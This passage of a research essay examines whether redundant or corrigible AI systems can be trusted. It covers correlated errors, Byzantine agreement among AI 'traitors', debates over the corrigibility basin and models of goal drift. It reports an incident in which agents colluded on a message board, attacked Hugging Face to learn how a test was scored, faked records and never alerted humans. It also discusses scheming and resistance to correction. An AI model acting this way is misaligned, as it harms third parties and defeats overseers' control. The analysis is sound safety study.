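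These studies mostly test knowledge, mathematics, code and judgement, so they do not measure b for alignment errors. Models from different developers may have quite different tendencies to flatter or deceive. But if developers use similar training methods that reward the same bad habits, b could be higher for alignment errors than for wrong answers about law.

### When the copies can talk to each other

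The systems discussed so far failed together because of something in their past, but systems can also influence each other while they work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a case from July 2026 in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work in isolation. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how the test was scored.

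About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Participation among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent announced a breakthrough. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so ignorance does not explain their behavior. One of them went on to write, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper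 authority.

The theorems assume that a component's fault rate does not depend on what most other components are doing. Here, an agent was far more likely to join once others had joined. A vote among the agents on the board at the height of the attack would have approved it by a large majority. But we can't conclude that 90% of all copies would have joined, because the 1,200 were a small and unrepresentative part of the tens of thousands. The agents that found the board were mostly looking for a way to cheat.

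Quantum engineers design their circuits so that a fault in one place cannot spread through a block. OpenAI isolated the agents for the same reason, but the isolation failed because the agents shared some infrastructure. Better isolation would stop this kind of spread, but it would not remove the tendency the copies share.

METR's own investigation shows how hard it can be to find an independent checker. Three people had six days to examine about 1,300 very long records, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. METR reports that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out.

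### How many traitors can a group survive?

Unlike the agents in the July incident, a system with goals of its own might set out to defeat a voting scheme. It could behave well in every test and fail only when failure would do the most damage, so we could learn very little from its measured failure rate. The quantum threshold theorem covers an adversary who controls what faulty gates do but not where the faults occur, so it offers no protection against a system that chooses when to fail.

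Computer scientists have a separate theory for participants that lie. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named its central problem, Byzantine agreement, in 1982, after an imaginary army whose generals include traitors. The loyal generals have to agree on a plan by exchanging messages. They can be sure of agreeing, whatever lies the traitors tell, only if fewer than a third of the generals are traitors.

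Three participants cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose a commander orders two lieutenants, Anna and Ben, to attack or retreat. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey. Anna hears "attack" from the commander, but Ben tells her that he heard "retreat". If Ben is lying, the commander is loyal and Anna must attack. If the commander is the traitor and gave them different orders, Ben is telling the truth. Anna cannot distinguish these two situations, so she has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Ben has to retreat if he hears "retreat", so a traitorous commander can make the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

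When the commander is the traitor, Ben has the same problem as Anna, with the orders reversed. He has heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Anna, so by the same reasoning he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things. Sending more messages doesn't help, because a traitor can repeat the same lie in each one.

Adding a third lieutenant, Carl, solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three reports. If Carl is the traitor, Anna still has correct reports from the commander and Ben, and Ben has correct reports from the commander and Anna. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants are all loyal and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, surviving t traitors takes at least 3t + 1 participants, for example 31 for ten traitors.

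The theorem holds even if the traitors conspire, say anything to anyone, and have unlimited intelligence. But it assumes that there are at most t of them, and that they cannot turn loyal participants into traitors, impersonate them, or stop them from talking to each other. If participants can sign their messages in a way nobody can forge, the one-third limit disappears, because Ben can no longer misreport an order that the commander signed. And if reliable software collects and counts the votes, as in many schemes for AI, loyal voters need only be a majority.

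Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety. If the commander is a traitor and gives everyone the same terrible order, the loyal lieutenants may all carry it out and still meet the theorem's conditions. A group of AI systems could likewise agree on a plan that its overseers would reject.

### Can anyone limit the number of AI traitors?

Suppose each of 31 AI systems independently has a 1% chance of being a traitor. The chance of more than ten traitors is then below one in 100 trillion. But suppose instead that all 31 are copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that its training gave it a settled aim of deceiving its overseers. Then there is a 1% chance that all 31 are traitors, and adding more copies doesn't change that.

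Copies differ somewhat, because they receive different inputs and their answers involve some randomness. If a model betrays its overseers only occasionally and unpredictably, its copies behave more like independent participants, and the bound may hold. The bound fails if the model has a stable hidden aim. Copies of such a model might not even need to communicate, because they can expect each other to reason the same way. METR observed that the agents in July immediately understood very terse messages, and suggested that this may have been because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks.

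For a stable aim, we should count separately trained models rather than copies, and there are few of those at the frontier. If four models come from four developers and each has an independent 10% chance of being a traitor, the chance of two or more traitors is about 5%. This only halves the risk of relying on a single model, and even that assumes the developers' methods don't fail for the same reasons. Nobody has established a limit on the number of traitors among systems with shared training, so we can't apply the bound just by running enough of them.

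One way to reduce the dependence is to use checkers that are built differently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and a group of open-weight models, which anyone can download, was only 0.07.

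A less accurate checker can therefore be the better partner. If two checkers miss a bad answer with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, then both miss it with probability

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Suppose that leading models each miss 10% of bad answers and that the benchmark's correlations apply. Two of them together would miss 4.8%. A leading model paired with a different one that misses 20% would miss only 2.8%. The pair would also block more good answers, because either checker can reject one. But these correlations come from honest mistakes, so a low correlation does not show that one model would refuse to collude with another. In July, copies of two different models joined the same attack.

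Inspecting a system's internals could also help, because it does not rely on the system's conduct or on a vote. In the July incident, about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained faked records of actions. But the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, and many openly acknowledged in it that they were breaking the rules. This made the reasoning valuable evidence, but it may not remain so if later systems learn that overseers read it.

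Even good inspection leaves some risk that a model has a hidden aim. If the chance of such an aim is 1% and inspection would miss it 20% of the time, the risk after a clean inspection is about 0.2%. Inspecting 30 more copies the same way would barely reduce that risk, since whatever hid the aim in one copy would probably hide it in all of them. To reduce it further, overseers would need inspection methods that fail for different reasons, and would have to estimate how often those methods fail together.

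Overseers can also use a weaker system as the checker, if they have good reason to believe it is incapable of plotting against them. The bound on traitors then rests on the checker's limited abilities rather than on assumptions about its motives. But a much more capable system may be able to mislead a weak checker, which is why Christiano wanted the members of his groups to have roughly equal abilities. A weak checker is therefore most useful for tasks it can judge, or where the stronger system has to break its work into steps simple enough for the checker to follow.

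The extreme case is a non-AI checker, such as a fixed limit on what a system may spend or which machines it may contact. Littlewood and Rushby's argument carries over quite well here. If the complex system is treacherous, we have to assume that it can choose when to fail and set P_A to 1, which leaves a bound of roughly C + P_B. With their example figures, that is about 1%, and making the simple limit more trustworthy lowers it further. The bound requires that the AI system cannot tamper with the limit, but the July agents put a great deal of effort into tampering with the systems that recorded and scored their work. The bound also covers only harms that people can describe in advance with a simple rule. For example, a spending limit can stop a system from emptying a bank account but not from giving dishonest advice.

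## Why do some researchers expect near-misses in alignment to correct themselves?

Voting and outside checkers can catch an AI system's errors. In 2017, Paul Christiano argued that the right kind of system would also help remove them. Developers could then build a system that is imperfectly aligned but close enough to help correct itself.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano had in mind an agent that acts on what its overseer wants now, including what the overseer wants the agent itself to be like. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, quotes the central passage in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* With its assumptions spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

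1. The agent tries to do what its overseer prefers, although its picture of those preferences is imperfect.
2. The overseer would like that picture to become more accurate.
3. Even with an imperfect picture, the agent can tell that the overseer wants this.
4. The agent therefore helps the overseer to find and correct its errors.
5. When it designs a successor, it aims for one that serves the overseer's preferences, not one that copies its own flawed picture of them.

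If all five hold, a whole neighbourhood of imperfect agents will move toward the same place.

An AI system with distorted values of its own behaves differently from one that aims to do what a person wants. Suppose a woman cares about her family's comfort and their privacy, and a system has learned only about comfort. If comfort is the system's own goal, it will build successors that also ignore privacy, and it has a reason to resist when she tries to add privacy to the goal, since this would reduce comfort somewhat. The distortion persists, or grows if each generation copies its goals imperfectly. If the system's goal is to do what she wants, it also starts out not knowing that she values privacy, but it has a reason to ask her, to listen when she complains and to tell its successors about privacy.

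An agent might also accept correction only because correction serves long-term values that it shares with its overseer. Christiano considers this fragile because, if the two sets of values differ even slightly, the agent can do better by its own standards by preventing correction, and it becomes the overseer's adversary. He sees the same danger in AI systems that infer people's values from their behavior, if the method of inference departs slightly from what those people would conclude on reflection. His argument therefore depends on an agent that accepts correction because its overseer wants it to.

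A lot depends on the third step. Christiano thinks an agent needs only a rough model of people to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, suggested that this seems easy only to humans. Christiano replied that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is objectively easier than inventing a misleading plan. Geoffrey Irving relied on a similar idea, that checking is easier than producing. Christiano's reply is good when the agent knows how its plan will affect people, but weaker when the agent misleads them by accident.

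Christiano also expects smarter agents to predict their overseers better, so if near-term systems are good enough, their successors should be too. But he sets aside whether a trained predictor keeps working in situations unlike its training, and he grants that learned corrigibility does not protect against this kind of failure.

The argument has a close parallel in quantum error correction, where measuring the syndrome reduces continuous drift to a few distinct errors. Christiano similarly says that a basin around corrigibility lets us treat failures as separate events instead of worrying about every slight deviation. If a corrigible agent repairs small deviations itself, only those large enough to destroy its corrigibility matter, and we can hope to count them. This helps justify his voting scheme, which treats every agent as either aligned or an adversary. However, this repair depends on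 the agent's motives, whereas the laws of physics guarantee the effect of a quantum measurement.

Christiano compares such agents to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, who drift back to the middle after a misstep, and contrasts them with walkers on a balance beam. He concedes that some small changes to a mind would still not correct themselves, so developers would have to find designs in which those changes are unlikely.

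### Repair by people

Other researchers have kept the idea of a basin but rely on something different to correct near-misses. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies mostly on people. In *0. CAST* (2024), he proposes "corrigibility as singular target", which means training an AI system to have corrigibility as its only goal.

Earlier proposals mostly added corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, which gave the system reasons to resist the constraint. A system with the goal of curing cancer, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then achieve that goal. If corrigibility is the system's only goal, this reason disappears. Harms regards obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down as results of one fairly simple property, which AI systems might learn more easily than the whole of human values.

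Training will probably not produce this property exactly. Harms hopes there is a basin around it, where a system close to it will cooperate while people test it, find its flaws and design a better version. His proposal might produce a system that does not resist when people try to fix training mistakes, such as rewarding the wrong behaviour or producing the wrong goal, but it does not prevent those mistakes.

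Hobson (2022), in *On corrigibility and its basin*, defines the basin as all the programs that are corrigible enough for human programmers to make them fully corrigible. He imagines an AI system that follows instructions perfectly except that it shuts down whenever it sees a picture of a banana. Its programmers can ask it whether it has any glitches and tell it to remove this one, so it is well inside the basin. The same goes for a system that tosses a coin when it receives contradictory instructions, if its programmers want it to do something else.

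On this definition, the basin is larger for people who are better at repairing the AI. Hobson points out that even an empty code editor would be in the basin of someone who could write a corrigible AI from scratch, though it is not in his own, at least if he has only a week to think. The basin's width therefore depends on the people making the repairs as well as the AI system, so it may shrink as AI systems become harder to understand, unless people have better tools or more help.

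Harms has since pointed out a difficulty with the metaphor: a system can be close to perfect corrigibility in its behaviour but far from it in design. Suppose some neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility, but none can reach it. Developers who start with a nearly corrigible network may notice its remaining flaws, and the network may help them look, but removing those flaws would require building an almost entirely new kind of mind. Harms considers it a significant extra assumption that small changes can always bring a system closer to perfect corrigibility. Without that assumption, repair could stall at something like an error floor.

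Some of Harms's colleagues are more pessimistic. In *Any corrigibility naysayers outside of MIRI?*, he reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe no such basin exists in practice, because they think corrigibility conflicts too strongly with the way capable agents pursue goals. He says he hasn't managed to learn much more about their reasoning. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who debates Harms in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, doubts that the proposal would make a superintelligence behave better on an early attempt, and he calls the basin "a misleading gloss" in the title of another post.

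Experiments could settle part of this disagreement, but few people seem to have run any. Harms says his proposal has led to essentially no empirical work, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers that test it, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him.

### Repair by reasoning

Roger Dearnaley expects a nearly aligned system to work out for itself that it should change its goals. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, he builds on value learning, an older proposal in which an AI system treats human values as something to discover and improves its estimate of them as evidence comes in. A value learner that starts close enough to the truth should get closer. Dearnaley claims that a capable system doesn't have to be built as a value learner, because it can see the case for value learning and adopt it.

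The system would reason as follows. It has limited knowledge and computing power, so its choices may be mistaken. A choice can only be mistaken relative to some purpose. Living things get their purposes from evolution, and the things they make get their purposes from them. Since people made the system, its purpose is whatever they intended, or should have intended if they made a mistake. It should therefore find out what people value and adjust its goals to match.

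Dearnaley says that three things have to be true for this to work:

- The system must be willing to change its goals. It also has to understand that it cannot use its present goals to judge a change, because they would always reject one.
- It must know that people want it to be aligned, and it must care. Dearnaley says that the system already has to be roughly aligned at this point.
- Repeated changes must bring the goals closer to human values overall, without leaving the basin on the way. He likens this to a large and difficult research project, so the system and the people working with it have to be very competent.

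Dearnaley's argument about purpose depends mostly on the requirement to care, because it doesn't seem able to motivate a system that doesn't care. People can learn that evolution shaped them to have descendants and still decide to use contraception. Similarly, an AI system could fully understand what its makers intended and be indifferent to it. The argument is more useful to a system that already wants to serve people and has to decide what this implies for its own goals.

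He recognises the related problem that models trained on human writing may think of themselves as having interests of their own, as evolved creatures do. He suggests questioning language models about each step of his argument to see whether they understand it. This would be a sensible test of the knowledge his argument requires, but a model can answer every question correctly without being motivated by the argument.

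### Repair by earlier AI systems

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers a time when people, possibly in a rush, defer to AIs by handing over nearly all the work of building successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. The hope is that the first AIs in charge would be in a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning that they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure that the systems they build are more so.

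This requires more than a basin around corrigibility, because a corrigible but foolish system might sincerely try to build a good successor and fail. Greenblatt wants the systems to remain corrigible to some group of people, but the systems also need good judgement on questions whose answers nobody can easily check, such as whether a new alignment method will still work on a much smarter system. Each generation has to improve this judgement by more than ordinary progress in AI would.

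Greenblatt adds several conditions:

- The first systems must not be scheming, that is, secretly working against the people who rely on them. He thinks this is a large part of the difficulty, but mostly assumes that developers deal with it separately.
- Tests of the systems' behaviour must not be badly misleading, as they would be if a system behaved differently whenever it noticed a test.
- The systems have to deal with dangers from outside, such as a rival's misaligned AI or terrorists, while they are still improving themselves.
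- They must have enough time.

Greenblatt describes the need for time with a "deference-goodness tax", the research effort needed to stay in the basin relative to the effort needed to make AI more capable. If a capability increase takes one month of research and the tax is 200%, staying in the basin takes two more months at the same level of effort. He thinks the tax could be negligible or could be ten times the effort spent on capabilities, and he expects it to fall eventually. The systems could also gain time, for example by coordinating with rivals or arguing for new policies.

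People can fill some gaps at first. For example, if the systems can be trusted with everything except strategy, people can make the strategic decisions until later systems are good enough, although people may soon be too slow. Greenblatt would also hand the task to systems only slightly more capable than it requires, because he expects smarter ones to be harder to align and more likely to scheme.

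He tentatively estimates that, after a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, over outside dangers. The estimate would be much lower without the condition of a good start, because it would then include the chance that the start goes badly.

He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works. His bigger worry is that it may be very hard to reach. If the systems can't measure their own alignment and wisdom well, they may spend far too little effort on improving them, and a bad enough start could lead straight to catastrophe.

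| Version | What should improve | What does the repairing | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | An agent that serves its overseer's current preferences | The overseer and the agent | The agent can tell that its overseer wants errors fixed |
| Harms | A system whose only goal is corrigibility | People, with the system's cooperation | Feasible repairs lead all the way to the goal |
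| Dearnaley | The goals of a nearly aligned system | The system's own reasoning | The system already cares what people want |
| Greenblatt | A line of successors | Earlier AI systems | Alignment and wisdom keep up with capability |

### What if the overseer is mistaken?

Dai objects that an overseer can be wrong about what matters. People may give too much weight to the ideology of their time, for example, or refuse to listen to arguments against their moral beliefs. Many powerful people prefer advisers who agree with them. Advanced AI may also create choices that nobody has faced before, such as which exotic experiences are safe to have, or how to treat messages that an AI has optimised for persuasion.

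Suppose a head of government dislikes criticism and tells a corrigible AI system to screen out advisers who disagree with him. At first the system mistakenly lets a few critics through, but it gets better at excluding them as he corrects it. The system now makes fewer errors by his standard, but he is less likely to discover his own mistakes. His instruction was a specification error, and correcting the system makes it follow that instruction more faithfully.

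Dai argues that we should treat the overseer and the corrigible system together as one agent with distorted values. To conclude that this agent is safe, we would need a second basin of attraction around the values the overseer would hold without the distortions. This assumes that people can be wrong about their own values, which some philosophers deny. If such a basin exists, it might also correct a system that learns human values directly and gets them slightly wrong, which would remove one of Christiano's reasons for preferring corrigibility.

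One commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* suggests that a second basin probably exists for those who are careful enough. A system could try to work out values roughly as people do, checking its reasoning for mistakes against its best current standard and improving that standard as it goes. People are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of thinking than about particular moral questions, so the process might remove mistakes faster than it adds them. The commenter concedes that the basin may be thick in some directions and very thin in others. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He estimated at the time that the equivalent of at most three people worked full-time on how AI should handle questions about philosophical method or about people's preferences over their own values.

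Another reply is that bad values are an existential danger only if they become permanent. On this view, corrigibility keeps values open to change, whereas a system that pursues its best guess about human values may make that guess permanent. Dai answered that an overseer who dislikes criticism can also use a corrigible system to make his values permanent, whereas people might be able to inspect what a system that learns human values had learned about such attitudes and see that they were unsafe.

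According to a further comment, a corrigible AI takes its corrections from people whose opinions depend partly on the society that AI helps to build. After several generations, this feedback loop could settle in any of several states. In an extreme case, everyone has electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre and nobody asks the AI to change anything. That state would be perfectly stable, but it would horrify most people today.

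Christiano argued that a corrigible system would not deliberately manipulate its user, because she would say no if asked whether she wanted it to secretly steer her toward some new value. But a system that makes its explanations as clear as possible might make them so persuasive that she accepts a false conclusion, without doing anything she would object to. The system has made no mistake if corrigibility means following her current views. If it means following her original views, it isn't clear what would bring either of them back to those views. Stuart Armstrong argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that any strong form of corrigibility requires working out what people value, especially when an AI makes powerful decisions with long-term effects.

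Dai's objection doesn't refute Christiano's narrower claim, since a system may still come closer to what its overseer intends. But it means a basin around corrigibility, however wide, is not enough to make the long-run outcome good.

### A million directions in which to drift

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether a corrigible system would stay corrigible. A modern AI system has millions or billions of adjustable parameters, and Byrnes argued that corrigibility is stable only if something pulls the system back from drift in every direction. Small risks add up across so many directions. If each of a million directions has an independent 99.9999% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only 37%.

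Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this reasoning proves too much. It could also show that AI systems are not dangerous, because danger would have to be stable in a million directions too. It could even suggest that 1 + 1 is probably not 2, since that requires it not to be 3, not to be 4, and so on, but a single proof rules out all those numbers at once. Shah thinks a single argument can similarly cover every direction of drift, because an intelligent system that wants to remain corrigible will not choose a change that makes it less so. Another participant compared this to refusing a pill that would make you slightly more willing to commit murder, whatever else the pill did for you.

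Shah is right that we can't draw a conclusion from the number of directions alone. The 37% figure depends entirely on assuming independence, the same assumption that made groups of AI models look more reliable than they are. But his general argument covers only changes that a system chooses, and Byrnes replied that many changes aren't chosen. A system can't know how a new idea will affect its motives until it has had the idea, and by then it may not want its old motives back.

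Byrnes told a story to show how this could happen. A corrigible AI reads about psychology to understand its supervisor, and realises how deeply she cares about her best friend. Because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it begins to care about the friend too. It then considers what it would do if the supervisor tried to harm the friend, and decides that in this one case it would not obey. It is no longer fully corrigible, although it never set out to change. If she told it to remove the exception, it might only pretend to. Byrnes admitted that this was a made-up story about a rather human machine, but thought the same was true of the case for the basin.

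The story would matter less if developers could train directly for corrigibility. Training adjusts a system in all directions at once to lower a numerical score of its errors. Byrnes said that he would accept the argument if developers had a perfect "corrigibility meter" to provide such a score. But no such meter exists, because a corrigible system and a deceptive one can do exactly the same things for different reasons and get the same score.

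Shah accepted that goals might drift, but saw this as a failure of competence that affects every goal, not just corrigibility. A system trained to make money could also drift away from that goal. He expected more intelligent systems to be better at keeping their goals stable. Byrnes asked whether systems would become able to keep their goals stable before they became able to do great harm if those goals changed. Shah's argument is reassuring only if stability comes first. Neither offered evidence on the order, which could well differ between designs.

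### How close is close enough?

A third participant pointed out that the debate had mixed up the claim that a fully corrigible system stays corrigible with the claim that a partly corrigible system helps people make it fully corrigible. Shah's version of the second claim was that if an intelligent system can keep its goals stable, a definition of corrigibility that is 95% correct should be enough for the system to help people reach 100%.

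Byrnes asked what it could mean for a system to be 95% corrigible. A system might always do what its supervisor wants, except that it will not allow the extinction of Amazonian frogs. This exception will almost certainly never come up, so the system behaves perfectly in nearly every situation and seems more than 99.9% corrigible. But it has a reason to stop its supervisor from removing the exception, so for the purpose of repair it might as well be 0% corrigible.

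Another commenter compared the basin to a space probe that people can reach only by radio. As long as the probe can receive instructions and reprogram itself, its makers can change almost anything about it, including the programming language it accepts. If they switch it to an awkward language, they can still undo the mistake, though with more difficulty. Similarly, if an AI system obeys only polite requests, its makers can politely ask it to obey all requests. But if the probe's makers send it a program that doesn't work, it stops responding to signals and they can no longer fix it.

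The comparison shows that whether an error can be repaired depends on whether it damages the channel for correction, far more than on its size. A strange language may be a huge change and still be repairable, whereas a single wrong character in the program that receives signals could lose the probe forever. Byrnes accepted that the comparison works for most flaws, but he worried that over a long enough time a system would develop one that it doesn't fit, such as the exception for the supervisor's friend.

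The commenter replied that a system that lies about such an exception is outside the basin. That is true, but it makes systems in the basin repairable by definition. The practical question is then how likely training is to put a system in the basin, and how likely later changes are to take it out.

### Motives, evidence and missing definitions

Arguments about motives make up much of the case for a basin of attraction, and they are its strongest part. If a system wants to do what its overseer wants, and knows that the overseer wants its mistakes fixed, it has a reason to help fix them. It has a similar reason to choose successors that also want what the overseer wants. We can see this without an experiment, just as we can see why someone who doesn't want to murder would refuse a pill that would make them want to.

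Whether real systems have such motives is an empirical question. Researchers would need evidence that training can produce these motives, that the motives survive learning and reflection, that people can find and repair the remaining flaws, and that systems become able to protect their goals before they become dangerous. They would also need evidence that a system meets Dearnaley's requirement that it care about people and Greenblatt's that it not be scheming. Even a system with the best motives may not correct errors faster than new ones arise.

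The idea of distance is the least developed part of the argument. "Close enough" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what to measure, and the frogs show that the share of situations in which a system behaves well is the wrong quantity. Christiano described his argument as informal and gave about even odds that corrigibility would turn out to be a clean concept that people could state in advance. Dai's second basin is even vaguer, because nobody has defined the values at its centre. Harms proposed a formal measure of corrigibility but later concluded that it would give an agent an incentive to take over the world.

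## Does a basin of attraction have an error threshold?

A basin of attraction describes where a system goes if nothing disturbs it, but each new generation of AI systems can introduce new errors, so the rate of new errors also matters. Two commenters have made this point informally. In a comment on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Abram Demski contrasted a process that removes mistakes faster than it adds them with building each system from one's current best guess, which amounts to a random walk. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, wrote that people and AI systems together must keep making progress on average, or the process will diverge.

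Neither of them gave any rates, but a very simple model is enough to make the condition exact.

### Drift and correction

Let x be the distance between a system's goals and what its overseers intend. In each generation, correction removes a share c of this deviation, and making the successor adds a new error e, so that

new x = (1 − c)x + e.

Correction works only while x is no greater than r, the radius of the basin. Beyond r, the system resists its overseers or deceives them, and c drops to zero. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure alignment on such a scale.

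The deviation stops changing at x = e/c, where correction removes as much as each generation adds. The lineage therefore stays in the basin if e/c is less than r, or equivalently if e is less than cr, the amount that correction removes at the edge of the basin. This makes cr a threshold for e in the weak sense.

Suppose e is 0.02 and r is 0.3, and the first system is perfectly aligned:

| Generation | No correction | c = 5% | c = 20% |
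|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Leaves the basin | generation 16 | generation 28 | never |

With c at 20%, the deviation settles at 0.1. With c at 5%, it would settle at 0.4, but the lineage leaves the basin first, when the deviation passes 0.3 in generation 28. The lowest value of c that keeps this lineage in the basin is e/r, or about 6.7%.

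All three lineages start at the centre of the basin, but two of them leave it, so starting close enough is not sufficient. A close start does help if correction is also fast enough. With c at 20%, a lineage that starts at 0.29, almost at the edge, moves to 0.25 in the next generation and eventually to 0.1.

Much of the debate has been about the size of r. Dearnaley argues in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* that even crude approximations to alignment have a basin, provided they contain a certain minimum. If he is right, weaker correction is enough. Doubling r to 0.6 would keep even the lineage with c at 5% inside the basin. But that lineage would still settle at 0.4, because a wider basin doesn't bring a system closer to what its overseers intend. If c is zero, the lineage will leave a basin of any finite width.

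Demski expected the basin to be thick in some directions and thin in others, and the condition has to hold in each direction. Suppose the basin extends 0.3 in most directions but only 0.05 in one, and the deviation would settle at 0.1 in all of them. The lineage then leaves the basin along the narrow direction in the fourth generation.

### Random errors

So far, every error has pushed the lineage the same way by the same amount. Suppose instead that errors are random and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Correction then keeps the deviation scattered around zero, with a standard deviation of s/√(c(2 − c)). With c at 20% and s at 0.05, this is about 0.083, so the lineage is usually well inside a basin of radius 0.3.

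The lineage will still leave the basin eventually. Even from the exact centre, there is a chance of about one in 500 million that the next error alone carries it past the edge, and from anywhere else the chance is higher. Because the risk in each generation never falls below this level, the chance of surviving n generations shrinks towards zero as n grows. The lineage is much more likely to leave after several moderate errors in the same direction than after one enormous error.

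The average wait depends very steeply on all three quantities:

| Radius r | Share corrected c | Size of errors s | Average wait before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.05 | about 4,000 generations |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.10 | about 30 generations |
| 0.15 | 20% | 0.05 | about 30 generations |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.05 | about 300 generations |
| 0.3 | none | 0.05 | about 40 generations |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.025 | over a trillion generations |

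Doubling the errors shortens the wait by a factor of more than 100, and halving the width of the basin has the same effect, because the wait grows roughly exponentially with cr²/s² for small c. The row without correction is Demski's random walk, in which each generation's errors add to the previous ones.

A lineage would never escape the basin if no single error could exceed cr, which is 0.06 when c is 20% and r is 0.3. Even a lineage at the edge would then stay inside. Developers who could strictly limit how much each generation changes would therefore have a guarantee against escape.

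Large, rare errors are the opposite case, and a normal distribution may greatly understate their probability. The makers of the space probe in Byrnes's debate could lose it forever by sending one bad program. If each generation has a one in 1,000 chance of a comparable error, the average wait before failure cannot exceed 1,000 generations, no matter how strong the correction is or how small the other errors are.

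### When the rates change

So far, e and c have been fixed, but both could change as AI systems become more capable. Suppose c stays at 20% while e starts at 0.02 and grows by 10% per generation. In generation 13, e exceeds the threshold of 0.06, but the deviation is 0.23 and the lineage is still inside the basin. The lineage leaves three generations later. Overseers who judged only by the deviation could easily conclude in generation 13 that their methods were working.

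*SAHOO* (2026), a framework for AI systems that improve themselves, requires a measure of goal drift to stay below a learned threshold in every cycle of improvement. This threshold acts as an alarm that limits x, but it doesn't show whether e is below cr. An alarm set at 0.2 would go off in generation 12 of the example, giving the overseers four generations' notice. That would be valuable if the measure tracked the real deviation and the overseers could still correct it. But a low reading is weak evidence of stability. With c at 5% and e constant at 0.02, the deviation in generation 5 is only 0.09, even though the lineage is already on course to leave the basin.

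One of the main disagreements between Dearnaley and Jeremy Gillen is whether c will rise or fall. Gillen expects testing and repair to deal quickly with the flaws developers can see and then run out of "fuel", because the remaining flaws will appear only when systems have more knowledge and freedom than they had in the tests. In the model, c would then fall toward zero. Dearnaley expects c to rise because more capable systems will do more of the alignment work themselves, provided their help is trustworthy. Even if he is right about c, he could be wrong that the lineage will be stable, because e may rise too. If both double, the deviation settles in the same place as before.

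They also disagree about whether a system will keep accepting correction as it learns. Gillen argues that a system may accept correction only because it is unsure what people want, in which case it will stop once it has enough evidence. For example, if a lineage's estimate of human values is an equally weighted average of all the corrections so far, the tenth correction moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the truth and the hundredth only a hundredth of the way. So c is 1/n in generation n, and the deviation is e(n + 1)/2. With e at 0.02, the deviation grows by 0.01 every generation and leaves a basin of radius 0.3 in generation 30.

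Dearnaley replies that a good reasoner never becomes impossible to correct. If people do something it had considered a one-in-a-billion event, it should suspect that the true explanation is one it has not thought of. This is a good answer for big mistakes, such as one that frightens people into trying to shut the system down, but it is less reassuring for slow drift, which may never produce anything so surprising.

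### What would make failure arbitrarily rare?

A basin on its own does not have a threshold in the strong sense. If errors always push the same way, the deviation settles at e/c, so making it 100 times smaller requires errors 100 times smaller. Even perfect correction leaves the latest generation's error. If errors are random, each generation has roughly the same chance of leaving the basin, so a long enough lineage will almost certainly leave it. An engineer who needs a longer quantum computation can add another level of encoding, but a basin has no equivalent level to add.

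Redundancy would have to come from outside the basin. Developers could, for example, make several independent attempts at setting each successor's goals and average the results. With N attempts, s falls by a factor of √N. If a single attempt has s at 0.10, the average wait for a failure is about 30 generations. Averaging four attempts raises it to about 4,000, and averaging 16 raises it to over a trillion. This is a threshold in the strong sense, since a modest increase in effort makes failure far rarer. But the errors must be independent. If a quarter of their variance comes from a shared source, s can never fall below 0.05, and the average wait can never exceed about 4,000 generations. It is also unclear how to average the goals of several AI systems.

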